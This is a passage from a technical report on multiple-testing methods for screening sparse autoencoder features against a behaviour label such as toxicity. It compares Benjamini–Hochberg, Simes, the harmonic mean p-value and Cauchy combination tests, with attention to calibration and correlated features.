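The claim holds only if the team runs BH once over everything it tested. Suppose the team instead runs BH separately on each of 28 layers at $q = 0.05$, and no feature in any layer is associated with the behaviour. If the layers are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one layer returns a non-empty list. The team can avoid this by pooling all the p-values into a single run, or by computing $S$ for each layer and correcting across the 28 results.

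### Picking features from the list

Hommel (1988), in *A stagewise rejective multiple test procedure based on a modified Bonferroni test*, describes the Simes test as a test of the overall hypothesis only. Benjamini and Hochberg credit Hommel with showing that, when some null hypotheses are false, the probability of at least one false rejection among the individual hypotheses can exceed the stated level. The size of the excess depends on how many real associations the screen contains.

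In the earlier toxicity screen, 190 swear-word features have p-values near zero. Suppose the other 16,194 have no association with the label and their p-values are independent. The 190 real discoveries alone raise the BH cut-off to $5.8 \times 10^{-4}$, and about ten of the unassociated features will fall below the final cut-off by chance. The list then has about 200 entries, roughly 5% of them false, which is consistent with BH's guarantee. But the chance that it contains at least one false entry is above 99.9%.

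Removing the swear-word features from the list would leave only false discoveries, which are there only because the swear-word features loosened the cut-off. If the team had excluded the 190 before running BH, there would have been a 5% chance of BH listing any of the remaining features.

Choosing the features that look interpretable has the same problem. A feature can respond clearly to sports vocabulary and still have passed the threshold because a few more of the toxic texts happened to mention football. A clear description of what a feature fires on doesn't establish that its association with the label is real. The false share among the chosen features could be lower than 5% or much higher, and we can't tell which from the FDR of the full list.

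Benjamini and Yekutieli advise controlling the FWER when using a single experiment to recommend one treatment out of several. A team that wants to name one feature from a single screen is in the same position and can use Bonferroni or Holm on the original p-values. It could also retest its chosen features on new prompts, where Bonferroni for ten features requires a p-value of only 0.005 or less. If the team has no new prompts and wants to choose features after seeing the results, closed testing built on Simes tests can give a lower bound on the number of real associations among them.

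### The false share of a single list

The FDR is the false share of the whole list, averaged over repetitions of the screen, so an FDR of 5% does not mean that 5% of the entries in a particular list are false. For example, if no feature is associated with the behaviour, BH can return an empty list 95% of the time and an entirely false one the other 5%, and still meet its guarantee. Benjamini and Hochberg chose to control the average because no procedure that ever rejects anything can keep the false share low in every data set.

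Correlation makes the false share vary more. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, derives an exact formula for it. Let $t = qR/L$ be the cut-off BH ends up with, and let $\hat{G}_0(t)$ be the fraction of the unassociated features whose p-values are at most $t$. Then

$$\frac{V}{R} = q \cdot \frac{L_0}{L} \cdot \frac{\hat{G}_0(t)}{t}.$$

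With thousands of independent features and a cut-off that is not too small, $\hat{G}_0(t)$ is close to $t$ and the false share is close to $qL_0/L$. With correlated features, many unassociated p-values can be small together in one data set and almost none in the next. Sun calculates that when the typical (root-mean-square) correlation between features is 0.1, the standard deviation of the false share is about 60% of its nominal value, while its average changes by about 1%. The average is stable partly because false and total discoveries rise together. This calculation assumes weak correlation and a screen that rejects a fixed fraction of its hypotheses, so it doesn't cover a screen that finds only a few features.

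Sun also ran BH on 1,000 simulated data sets with noise from real gene-expression measurements, where the typical correlation was 0.28. At $q = 0.1$ the false share averaged 0.080, within the guarantee, but its standard deviation across data sets was 0.128. It averaged 0.015 in the 20% of data sets with the lowest false shares and 0.271 in the 20% with the highest.

A long list of BH discoveries can still contain a much larger share of false ones than $q$. In a leukaemia data set with 7,128 genes, BH at $q = 0.1$ made 1,579 discoveries, and Sun estimates that 54% of them are false. The estimation method tends to overestimate, but even half that figure would be well above 10%. By the same estimate, the unassociated genes had 6.6 times as many p-values below the cut-off as they should have had, and those extra p-values helped make the list so long.

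## The harmonic mean p-value as a test of many features at once

The Simes test judges a whole dictionary by the single rank at which $L\,p_{(i)}/i$ is smallest. The harmonic mean p-value (HMP) uses every p-value in the screen. With weights $w_i$ that sum to 1, it is

$$\mathring{p} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i/p_i}.$$

With equal weights, the HMP is $L$ divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the p-values. In the ten-feature example from the previous section, the reciprocals add up to 470.4, so the HMP is 10/470.4, or 0.021. The ordinary average of the same p-values is 0.194. The smallest p-value, 0.006, supplies 35% of the sum of reciprocals, and the four largest together supply 3%.

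The statistician I. J. Good proposed the HMP in 1958, rather apologetically. Wilson (2019), in *When is a harmonic mean p-value a Bayes factor?*, quotes Good's advice against using it "if the statistician can think of anything better to do". Wilson had missed Good's papers when writing *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests*, the article that made the method well known. That article worked out how the HMP behaves under the global null, so that a team can attach an error rate to it. (It also gave a rule for testing subsets of the hypotheses, which Wilson later had to correct.)

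### Why the smallest p-values dominate

If a p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, its reciprocal exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x$, for any $x \ge 1$. This probability falls so slowly as $x$ grows that the reciprocal has an infinite mean. The average of many such reciprocals doesn't approach a fixed value as more are added, as an average of heights would, because a single reciprocal can be as large as thousands of others combined.

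For the HMP of 16,384 features to be 0.01, the reciprocals of their p-values must add up to about 1.64 million. A single feature with a p-value of $10^{-6}$ contributes 1 million to that sum, while a thousand features with p-values of 0.01 contribute only 100,000 in total. The HMP is therefore good at detecting a signal concentrated in a few features and poor at detecting a weak one spread over many.

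If a dictionary contained every feature twice, the HMP would stay the same, because the number of tests and the sum of reciprocal p-values would both double. The Simes p-value would not change either, but the Bonferroni threshold would halve.

### An average over competing hypotheses

Wilson derived the HMP by model averaging. Suppose each feature has a competing hypothesis about the same labels, that the feature is associated with the behaviour. Let $R_i$ be the maximised likelihood ratio for feature $i$, which is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of its hypothesis divided by their likelihood under the null. The weighted average of the $R_i$ then measures the evidence for the whole set of hypotheses against their common null.

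The link to p-values comes from a standard large-sample result, Wilks' theorem. When the alternative has two more free parameters than the null, $2\log R_i$ follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom if the null is true. The chance that such a variable exceeds $x$ is $e^{-x/2}$, so

$$p_i = e^{-\log R_i} = \frac{1}{R_i},$$

and the average likelihood ratio is exactly $1/\mathring{p}$. With other numbers of parameters the match is only approximate.

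This reasoning fits best when at most one of the hypotheses can be true, but in a toxicity screen dozens of features may be associated with the label at once. That doesn't invalidate the test, because its error rate depends on how the p-values behave under the global null, not on the motivation for averaging them. But another way of combining the p-values may then have more power.

A team can use the weights to include what it already knows. Wilson's analysis favours larger weights for hypotheses that are more plausible in advance and smaller weights for tests with more power. For example, a team could give extra weight to features whose descriptions mention insults, as long as it fixes the weights before looking at the labels.

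Good had also claimed that the HMP is inversely proportional to a Bayes factor averaged over the hypotheses. In reply to a comment by Held, Wilson agreed that this fails for alternatives where the Bayes factor levels off as the p-value shrinks. It is safer to treat the HMP as a test statistic and calibrate it.

### How far the HMP can be from the Simes p-value

The HMP is at most the Simes p-value $S$ and at least $S$ divided by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/L$. Chen, Liu and colleagues state both bounds in *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, and each takes a few lines to derive for equal weights.

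For the first, pick any rank $i$. The $i$ smallest p-values are all at most $p_{(i)}$, so their reciprocals add up to at least $i/p_{(i)}$. The full sum of reciprocals is at least as large, which gives

$$\mathring{p} = \frac{L}{\sum_j 1/p_j} \le \frac{L\,p_{(i)}}{i}.$$

This holds at every rank, including the one that defines $S$, so $\mathring{p} \le S$. For the second bound, the definition of $S$ means that $p_{(i)} \ge iS/L$ at every rank. Taking reciprocals and adding them up gives

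$$\frac{1}{\mathring{p}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{1}{p_{(i)}} \le \frac{1}{S}\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1L\right).$$

The HMP equals $S$ when all the p-values are the same. It reaches the lower bound when the p-values are proportional to their ranks, so that the second smallest is twice the smallest, the third is three times the smallest, and so on. For 16,384 features, the HMP is then $S$ divided by 10.3. This divisor is the sum that Benjamini and Yekutieli use to correct BH.

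Pure noise produces p-values much like the second pattern. Independent uniform p-values tend to spread out evenly between 0 and 1, so the $i$-th smallest of 16,384 is usually near $i/16{,}384$. If the p-values had exactly these values, $S$ would be 1 and the HMP would be 0.097. A harmonic mean of 0.1 is therefore an ordinary result when no feature in the dictionary is associated with the behaviour, even though it may look like weak evidence for an association.

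### Calibrating the HMP

With independent features, the Simes test has exactly its stated error rate. The HMP is smaller than the Simes p-value $S$ with probability 1, so a team that uses it directly as a p-value rejects a true global null too often at every level. Chen and colleagues prove this in *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values* and extend the result to several kinds of dependence, including normal test statistics with no positive correlations. They also prove that no constant multiplier corrects the HMP for every $L$, because at a fixed level the correction it needs grows in proportion to $\log L$.

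Wilson knew that treating the harmonic mean directly as a p-value leads to too many rejections, and recommended calibrated thresholds. A generalised central limit theorem, which unlike the ordinary one covers terms with an infinite mean, shows that $1/\mathring{p}$ approaches a Landau distribution as the number of independent terms grows. In Wilson's parametrisation, the distribution has location $\log L + 0.874$ and scale $\pi/2$. The calibrated p-value is the probability that a variable with this distribution exceeds the observed $1/\mathring{p}$.

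The table gives Wilson's thresholds for the HMP. The last column, calculated for this report from the same distribution, shows how often a team would reject a true global null if it used 0.05 as the threshold instead.

| Features tested | Threshold for α = 0.05 | Threshold for α = 0.01 | Threshold for α = 0.001 | Error rate if read directly at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.0090 | 0.00099 | 9.2% |
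| 10,000 | 0.031 | 0.0088 | 0.00098 | 11.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.029 | 0.0086 | 0.00098 | 14.5% |

At $\alpha = 0.05$ the threshold is close to $1/(\log L + 22.9)$, which gives 0.031 for 16,384 features. Comparing the HMP directly with 0.05 would give an error rate of about 12% for that many features. The correction grows without limit as the dictionary gets larger, but so slowly that doubling the dictionary's size barely changes it. With about 80 million independent tests, the HMP of pure noise would fall below 0.05 half the time.

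Reading the HMP directly as a p-value is almost exact at $\alpha = 0.001$, as Yang and Xue's result on very large sums would suggest. The HMP is that small only when the reciprocals of the p-values sum to at least $1000L$. Each of the $L$ features has a probability of $1/(1000L)$ of reaching that sum alone, and these probabilities add up to 0.001.

The calibration assumes that p-values are uniform under the null hypothesis, but the p-values of rare features are not. For a feature that fires five times, with balanced labels, the reciprocal of the one-sided Fisher p-value is only about 3 on average. If much of the dictionary is this sparse, the sum of reciprocals under the global null is smaller than the Landau distribution predicts, and the threshold is stricter than necessary. Wilson (2020), in *Generalized mean p-values for combining dependent tests*, warned that conservative p-values could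 greatly reduce the power of this class of methods. Filtering out the rarest features first should reduce the problem.

### Does the HMP reject whenever BH does?

In the 2019 article, Wilson stated that whenever BH finds significant hypotheses, the HMP will find significant hypotheses or groups of them. If the HMP is compared directly with 0.05, this follows from the first bound, because BH at level 0.05 returns a non-empty list exactly when $S \le 0.05$, and the HMP is then also at most 0.05. But this direct comparison doesn't have a 5% error rate. The calibrated test compares the HMP with 0.031, and the bound doesn't guarantee that the HMP is that small.

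A single strong feature is enough for a counterexample. Suppose one feature has a p-value of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and the other 16,383 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as noise would be. BH selects the one feature, because its p-value is just below the Bonferroni threshold of $3.05 \times 10^{-6}$. The reciprocals add up to about 502,000, so the HMP is 0.033 and the calibrated p-value is about 0.055, which is too high for the calibrated test to reject. A simpler but unrealistic case is a screen in which every p-value is 0.04. BH selects the entire dictionary, and the calibrated HMP again doesn't reject.

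The HMP can also reject the global null when BH selects no features. Suppose ten features have p-values of $4 \times 10^{-6}$, $8 \times 10^{-6}$ and so on up to $4 \times 10^{-5}$, and the rest are noise as before. Each of the ten narrowly misses its BH threshold, $S$ is 0.066, and BH at 0.05 selects none of them. The HMP combines the evidence from all ten. Its value is 0.018, which gives a calibrated p-value of about 0.024, so the test rejects.

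So neither test always rejects when the other does. Wilson reported simulations in which the calibrated HMP had more power than Simes, but those results are averages over particular kinds of signal and don't show that the HMP rejects whenever BH does.

### Correlated features

Wilson calculated the HMP thresholds for independent tests, though the 2019 article described the HMP as robust to positive dependence. Goeman, Rosenblatt and Nichols disputed the robustness claim in a letter the same year. In their model of dependent p-values, with the dependence parameter set to 0.2, the calibrated test rejects a true global null 9% of the time instead of 5%.

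Wilson, in *Trade-offs in model averaging using multilevel tests*, accepted the figure and called the limitation important, but denied that it showed an error in the theory. The reply points to a mathematical result under which the HMP keeps its stated level as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, provided that

$$P(p_j < x \mid p_i < x) \to 0 \quad \text{as } x \to 0$$

for every pair of tests. As in Yang and Xue's condition on dependence, two features must very rarely have extreme p-values together. Goeman, Rosenblatt and Nichols's model appears to meet this condition, and in simulations with 100,000 p-values the error rate did approach $\alpha$ as $\alpha$ became small.

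The condition takes effect only far out in the tail. For two one-sided tests with normal statistics and a correlation of 0.5, if one p-value is below 0.05, the other is also below 0.05 about 24% of the time. At the Bonferroni threshold for 16,384 features, the figure is under 1%. The theory covers the second case, but a team that tests at the 0.05 level can be affected by the first. Wilson conceded that the result establishes robustness for small $\alpha$ but not necessarily at 0.05, so in practice the critics are right for anyone using that conventional level. The reply also reports that the Simes and Bonferroni tests hold up in the same model.

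Wilson (2020) examined this more systematically, simulating 10,000 data sets of 1,000 equally correlated tests for each setting. The calibrated HMP's false positive rate stayed near its 5% target but exceeded it somewhat for correlations between 0.2 and 0.6. The Simes test showed no such excess. Correlation can matter because a common factor can lower many p-values together. The HMP adds their reciprocals, so together they can produce a significant result even if none of them is extreme.

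In the same simulations, the HMP often had an appreciably higher rejection rate than Simes when 100 or all 1,000 of the tests had weak real effects. Part of that advantage came from its higher error rate. When Wilson compared the two tests at equal actual error rates, the HMP was still more powerful for these diffuse signals, but its advantage shrank as the correlation rose, and in some cases Simes was more powerful. Simes was also more powerful when only one of the 1,000 tests had a real effect. Wilson concluded that both tests are good compromises between caution and power, with Simes the more cautious of the two.

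The HMP can need less correction under strong dependence than under weak dependence. If every feature had the same p-value, the HMP would equal it and need no correction. Chen and colleagues studied a less extreme case, the Clayton family of distributions, in which very small p-values tend to occur together. When the dependence is strong enough (a Clayton parameter of at least 1), dividing the level by 1.131 is enough for any number of tests and any level up to 0.1. At $\alpha = 0.05$ that gives a threshold of 0.044, more lenient than the one for independent features. These distributions violate Wilson's condition, since a p-value below $x$ comes with a second one below $x$ at least half the time, however small $x$ is. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the HMP to work well.

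A team rarely knows which of these models resembles its dictionary. Chen and colleagues recommend the Simes or Cauchy tests over the HMP because those tests need no correction for independent p-values or for a range of dependent ones.

### The correction for any dependence

*Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) gives multipliers that make an average of p-values valid under any form of dependence. For the arithmetic mean, the multiplier is 2. For the geometric mean, $e$ (about 2.72) is always enough. For the harmonic mean, the multiplier grows with the number of tests $L$, and its ratio to $\log L$ approaches 1 as $L$ increases.

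It approaches 1 slowly, so $\log L$ is too small a multiplier for any realistic screen. Chen, Liu and colleagues give the exact value as

$$\frac{(y+L)^2}{(y+1)L}, \quad \text{where } y > 0 \text{ solves } y^2 = L\{(y+1)\log(y+1) - y\}.$$

For 16,384 features this factor is 13.2, compared with 9.7 for $\log L$. A team that wants a 5% error rate without assuming anything about dependence must therefore compare the HMP with 0.0038 instead of 0.031.

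The same number implies that, under the least favourable dependence, a test that rejects when the HMP is below the Landau threshold of 0.031 has an error rate of about 40%. For 1,000 tests at the 0.01 level, Wilson calculated a worst-case error rate of 6.2 times the target using $\log L$ as the multiplier, but the exact formula gives about nine times. Wilson did not regard dependence this unfavourable as realistic, and the inflation in the simulations was far smaller.

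The protection greatly reduces power. Bonferroni is also valid under any dependence, and the corrected HMP gives a smaller p-value than Bonferroni only if the reciprocals add up to more than 13.2 times the largest of them. That takes at least 14 features, with p-values all close to the smallest one. In Wilson's simulations, the worst-case thresholds usually had less power than Bonferroni, and the HMP with its worst-case threshold never had more power than Simes.

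## The Cauchy combination test

The HMP needs a threshold that changes with the number of features. The Cauchy combination test (CCT) uses the same threshold for a dictionary of any size, and Liu and Xie proposed it as a test whose p-value would also stay accurate when features are correlated. Its statistic is

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i \tan\{(0.5 - p_i)\pi\},$$

where the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. The tangent turns a p-value of 0.5 into 0, 0.05 into 6.31, 0.001 into 318 and 0.95 into −6.31. If a p-value is uniform, its transformed value follows the standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero with tails so heavy that it has no mean. The combined p-value is the probability that a standard Cauchy variable exceeds $T$,

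$$p = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan T}{\pi},$$

so the test rejects the global null at the 5% level when $T$ is above 6.31.

In the ten-feature example, the transformed p-values sum to 146.5. With equal weights, $T$ is 14.6 and the combined p-value is 0.022, about half the Simes p-value of 0.043.

### Independent features and identical features

The CCT has exactly its stated error rate in two opposite cases. The first is independence. A standard Cauchy variable $X$ satisfies $E(e^{isX}) = e^{-|s|}$, so for independent p-values

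$$E(e^{isT}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} e^{-w_i|s|} = e^{-|s|},$$

because the weights sum to 1. This means that $T$ is itself a standard Cauchy variable, whatever the value of $L$.

The other case is a dictionary in which every feature has the same p-value. All the terms are then equal, so $T$ is that transformed p-value, which is again standard Cauchy. For example, if all 16,384 p-values were 0.04, the combined p-value would be 0.04.

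Other tests usually need very different thresholds when the features are independent and when they are identical. A test based on the smallest p-value needs roughly the Bonferroni threshold in the first case and 0.05 in the second. Liu and Xie report that the idea for the CCT came from noticing that an average of Cauchy variables has the same distribution in both cases. Between these extremes, $T$ is generally not exactly Cauchy, and the error rate depends on how the features are related.

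### The link to the harmonic mean

For small $p$, $\tan\{(0.5 - p)\pi\}$ is close to $1/(\pi p)$. At $p = 0.1$ the values are 3.08 and 3.18, and at $p = 0.001$ they agree to five digits. The HMP sums $1/p$, so both tests give small p-values the same relative weight. When a few small p-values dominate, $T$ is about $1/(\pi\mathring{p})$ and the combined p-value is close to the harmonic mean. In the ten-feature example, the combined p-value is 0.022 and the harmonic mean is 0.021.

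The tests differ in how they treat large p-values. The HMP needs its calibrated threshold because the average reciprocal of pure-noise p-values grows like $\log L$. The CCT doesn't need one because it converts p-values near 1 into large negative terms, which offset the large positive terms from p-values near 0. Both kinds of term get larger as the screen grows. If 16,384 p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the half below 0.5 would add about 3 to $T$ and the half above would subtract about 3.

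In Yang and Xue's simulation with 400 independent tests, the CCT kept close to its 5% level, while the harmonic mean, used directly as a p-value, rejected 8.4% of the time.

### What Liu and Xie proved about correlated features

Liu and Xie's first theorem concerns a fixed number of two-sided tests. It assumes that the test statistics are normal and that every pair of them is jointly normal, but it allows any correlation matrix. Under the global null,

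$$\frac{P(T > t)}{P(C > t)} \to 1 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

where $C$ is a standard Cauchy variable. Equivalently, the ratio of the true error rate to $\alpha$ approaches 1 as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero. The usual reason is the same as for the HMP at small $\alpha$: a very large sum almost always comes from a single very large term, so the correlations hardly matter.

A second theorem lets $L$ grow along with the threshold $t$. It keeps the assumption of pairwise normality and adds three conditions:

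- the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix stays below some constant;
- no correlation comes arbitrarily close to 1 or −1;
- $L$ grows more slowly than $t^c$ for some $c$ below 1/2, and therefore more slowly than the square root of the threshold.

A 5% test of a whole dictionary is far outside the range described by the last condition. For 16,384 features, $L^2$ is about 270 million, and a threshold that high corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about $10^{-9}$, whereas the 5% threshold is only 6.31. A limit theorem sets no exact cut-off for a single screen, but it also gives no assurance at the 5% level.

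The eigenvalue condition rules out a common factor that affects the entire dictionary. If every pair of features had a correlation of 0.1, the largest eigenvalue would be about 1,640, and it would keep growing with $L$. Long, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures*, replaced the normality and eigenvalue conditions with weaker ones on pairs of p-values. Two p-values must very rarely be extremely small together, as in Wilson's condition for the HMP, and one must very rarely be extremely small while the other is extremely close to 1. These conditions allow a common factor, but $L$ must still grow more slowly than the square root of the threshold.

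The evidence for larger values of $\alpha$ comes mostly from simulations. Liu and Xie took the correlations among 293,426 genetic variants from a study of Crohn's disease with 997 people, simulated a million sets of test statistics with no real effects, and found that the CCT's p-values were accurate. In the real data, two variants passed the Bonferroni threshold. They set these two aside and combined the other 293,424 p-values, which took about a second and gave a p-value of 0.030, evidence that at least one more variant is associated with the disease.

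Gui, Jiang and Wang (2023), in *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests*, proved that the CCT and the HMP are both valid as $\alpha$ approaches zero, but also become equivalent to Bonferroni. This holds for a fixed number of normal test statistics with no perfect correlations. The theorems therefore give the strongest protection where the CCT adds the least power. At the 5% level, the CCT can detect a signal from several p-values that each narrowly miss Bonferroni's threshold, but its error rate depends on the kind of correlation.

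### When the test rejects too often

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests*, simulated 100,000 data sets from a simple case in which the CCT exceeds its stated error rate. They drew two independent Cauchy statistics and then gave the second the same sign as the first. Each p-value is still uniform, but the two are always on the same side of 0.5, so a negative term can never offset a positive one.

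With only two tests, the excess is small at conventional levels. Integrating over the two distributions gives an error rate of about 5.6% at the 5% level and 37% at the 30% level. But if 16,384 features shared a sign in this way and were otherwise independent, the CCT would reject a true global null at the 5% level about a third of the time.

Ordinary correlation can produce a milder version of this. Suppose many features fire more often on long texts, and the toxic texts in the sample happen to be slightly longer than the clean ones. The one-sided test statistics of all these features then rise together. Ota (2026), in *Fixed-level calibration of the Cauchy combination test*, studied the simplest model of such a shift,

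$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,V + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $V$ is a common factor, the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent noise, all of them are standard normal, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two features. When $L$ is large and $\rho$ is small, $T$ behaves approximately like

$$C + 0.60\,\sqrt{\rho}\,(\log L)^{3/2}\,V,$$

with $C$ again a standard Cauchy variable, independent of $V$. The second term is the problem, because it can push $T$ over the threshold even though no feature is associated with the behaviour.

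For 16,384 features and a correlation of 0.01, one standard deviation of $V$ moves $T$ by 1.8, and the formula gives an error rate of about 5.6%. At a correlation of 0.1, the shift is 5.7, nearly as large as the threshold. In Ota's simulations, the error rate of the 5% test exceeded 15% at a correlation of about 0.10 with 20,000 tests and about 0.07 with 80,000.

Ota proved that the error rate at a fixed level approaches $\alpha$ only if $\rho(\log L)^3$ shrinks to zero. This doesn't contradict Liu and Xie, because their theorems let $\alpha$ shrink, which raises the threshold. The shift caused by $V$ is negligible compared with a threshold in the thousands, but not compared with 6.31, the threshold at $\alpha = 0.05$.

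Ota also uses the model to correct the test. The correction estimates $\rho$ from the spread of the test statistics, which vary less among themselves when they share a common factor, and then computes the p-value from the formula above instead of from the Cauchy distribution. This kept the error rate below about 7.5% in the same simulations. The correction assumes a single factor that affects all features equally, and Ota does not establish whether it works with several factors.

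These results are for one-sided tests. A two-sided p-value depends only on $|Z_i|$, so the main effect of $V$ cancels. A second-order effect remains, which Ota does not work out. This difference may explain why published simulations seem to disagree. Liu and Xie's favourable results used two-sided tests. Yang and Xue used one-sided tests on sums of 400 coin flips. With 800 tests and a correlation of 0.5 between the flips, the CCT's error rate was 10.5% at the 5% level. At the 0.1% level it was 0.12%, which is consistent with the theory for small $\alpha$.

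### Features with p-values near 1

The negative terms that remove the $\log L$ drift can also hide a real association. If a one-sided test gives a feature a p-value of 0.999999, its transformed value is about −318,000, which lowers $T$ by 19.4 after division by 16,384. To bring $T$ back to 6.31, another feature would need a p-value of about $7.5 \times 10^{-7}$, a quarter of the Bonferroni threshold.

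P-values this close to 1 are expected in a one-sided screen. A feature for polite phrasing that fires mainly on clean texts is strongly associated with the label, but in the opposite direction from the one tested. A few such features can cancel the evidence from all the features that respond to toxicity.

A p-value of exactly 1 is worse, because it makes the combined p-value 1 regardless of the other p-values. Dropping the features that never fire doesn't solve this, because the one-sided Fisher test also gives a p-value of 1 to any feature that fires only on clean texts. In that case, the test sums the probabilities of every possible outcome. With balanced labels, half of the unassociated features that fire on a single text will have a p-value of 1 for this reason.

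Negative correlation between features also causes cancellation. In a one-sided simulation by Yang and Xue, where neighbouring test statistics had a correlation of −0.9, the CCT rejected a true global null only about 2% of the time at the 5% level. The test is still valid here, but it loses power.

Two-sided tests solve the problem of direction. The feature for polite phrasing now has a very small p-value and counts as evidence, but the claim becomes that some feature is associated with toxicity, positively or negatively. The label-free filter for rare features removes many of the p-values equal to 1.

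These two measures are still not enough with Fisher's exact test. The usual two-sided version adds the probabilities of all outcomes no more likely than the observed one, so it gives a p-value of 1 whenever the firings split between the labels in the most likely way. For an unassociated feature that fires on 17 prompts, with balanced labels, this happens about 37% of the time. Even with 400 firings it happens about 4% of the time, often enough to make $T$ minus infinity in practically every screen. A team that wants to use the CCT therefore needs either nearly continuous p-values, for example from a two-sided permutation test on the mean activation of features that fire often, or a transformation without a negative half.

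### The half-Cauchy version

Liu, Meng and Pillai (2025), in *A Heavily Right Strategy for Integrating Dependent Studies in Any Dimension*, proposed such a transformation. Their statistic is

$$T_{\mathrm{HC}} = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i \cot\!\left(\frac{\pi p_i}{2}\right).$$

If $p_i$ is uniform, its term follows a half-Cauchy distribution, the positive half of the Cauchy. A small p-value contributes about $2/(\pi p)$, and a p-value of 1 contributes zero.

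Without negative terms, the drift returns. Liu, Meng and Pillai show that, for many independent p-values with equal weights,

$$T_{\mathrm{HC}} - \frac{2}{\pi}(\log L + 0.423)$$

approaches a Landau distribution, the same family that Wilson used to calibrate the HMP. They recommend this approximation for 1,000 or more tests and give an exact numerical method for smaller sets. The 5% threshold is 12.7 for a single test and 16.2 for 26 tests, and the Landau formula gives about 20.5 for 16,384. Using 12.7 for the full dictionary would produce an error rate of about 11% even if the features were independent.

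A simpler remedy, from Chen, Xu and Gao (2025) in *Truncated Cauchy Combination Test*, has the same problem. They drop every term with a p-value above 0.5 and compare the rest with the ordinary Cauchy distribution. They prove that this is accurate as the tail probability goes to zero, but at the 5% level a screen of 16,384 independent features would again have an error rate of about 11%. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026), which combines p-values to check a statistical model's predictions, reports that the truncated version always had slightly more power than the original. Dropping negative terms can only increase $T$, so with an unchanged threshold the truncated test rejects whenever the original does, including when the global null is true.

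The table shows the results of four tests on the two screens from the previous section where BH and the HMP gave different results, and on a third screen with one p-value near 1. Each screen has 16,384 features, and the p-values not listed are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Notable p-values in the screen | Simes | Calibrated HMP | CCT | Calibrated half-Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.049 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 0.055 |
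| Ten from $4 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.066 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| One at $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and one at 0.999999 | 0.049 | 0.055 | 0.975 | 0.055 |

Unlike Simes and the HMP, the CCT rejects at the 5% level in both of the first two screens. In the third, a single feature with a p-value near 1 raises the CCT's combined p-value to 0.975 but does not affect the other three tests. The half-Cauchy test and the calibrated HMP agree to three decimal places in every row, because both depend almost entirely on the reciprocals of the smallest p-values. A team that already uses the calibrated HMP would therefore gain little by switching to the half-Cauchy test for a screen of this size.

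## Dependence among features, and calibration by shuffling labels

When features are correlated, the actual error rates of BH, the HMP and the CCT can differ from their stated rates by amounts that depend on the pattern of correlation. A team screening features has the full table of activations, so it can measure these correlations. It can also avoid modelling them by comparing its results with those from the same screen run on shuffled labels.

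### Why the p-values are correlated

A screen tests every feature on the same prompts with the same labels. If the toxic texts in the sample happen to mention football more often than the clean ones, every feature that responds to football will have a small p-value.

Liu and Xie give the algebra for a simple test. Let $Z_i$ be the column of activations of feature $i$ on $n$ prompts and $Y$ the column of labels, all standardised to have mean 0 and variance 1. The test statistic is $X_i = Z_i^{\top} Y/\sqrt{n}$. If the labels are independent of the activations and of each other, then

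$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, X_j) = \frac{1}{n} Z_i^{\top}\, E(YY^{\top})\, Z_j = \frac{Z_i^{\top} Z_j}{n},$$

which is the correlation of the two activation columns. Two features whose activations have a correlation of 0.5 across the prompts will therefore have test statistics with a correlation of 0.5, even if neither has anything to do with toxicity.

For tests that only count firings, the matching quantity is the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, uses it to measure how often features fire together. If features $i$ and $j$ fire $N_i$ and $N_j$ times in $n$ observations, and together $N_{ij}$ times,

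$$\varphi = \frac{nN_{ij} - N_iN_j}{\sqrt{N_i(n-N_i)\,N_j(n-N_j)}}.$$

Neither formula uses the labels' values, so a team can compute the correlations before looking at the labels. It needs the activations, because it can't reliably infer the correlations from the features' decoder directions. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can have the same decoder direction and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and activations that are always proportional.

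### Where the correlations come from

The table gives the phi coefficient for some typical relations between two features, with illustrative firing rates.

| Relation between the features | Share of tokens on which each fires | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A general feature and a specific one that fires only when it does | 4% and 1% | 0.49 |
| Near-duplicates that share half of their combined firings | 1% and 1% | 0.66 |
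| Parts of a split concept that never fire together | 1% and 1% | −0.01 |
| Opposite features that never fire together | 40% and 40% | −0.67 |

Larger dictionaries often split a concept into several features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models and examined three hierarchies of concepts, such as geography. The two largest sizes gave the best recovery at every level, so a large dictionary can contain both a general feature and its more specific versions, which tend to fire together.

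Near-duplicate features are also common enough to matter. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found five features for coffee in one layer of a single SAE. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) compared features of image models with their closest siblings in a learned hierarchy. About 1,700 features of one model and 700 of another fired together with their closest sibling on more than half of the inputs that activated either feature.

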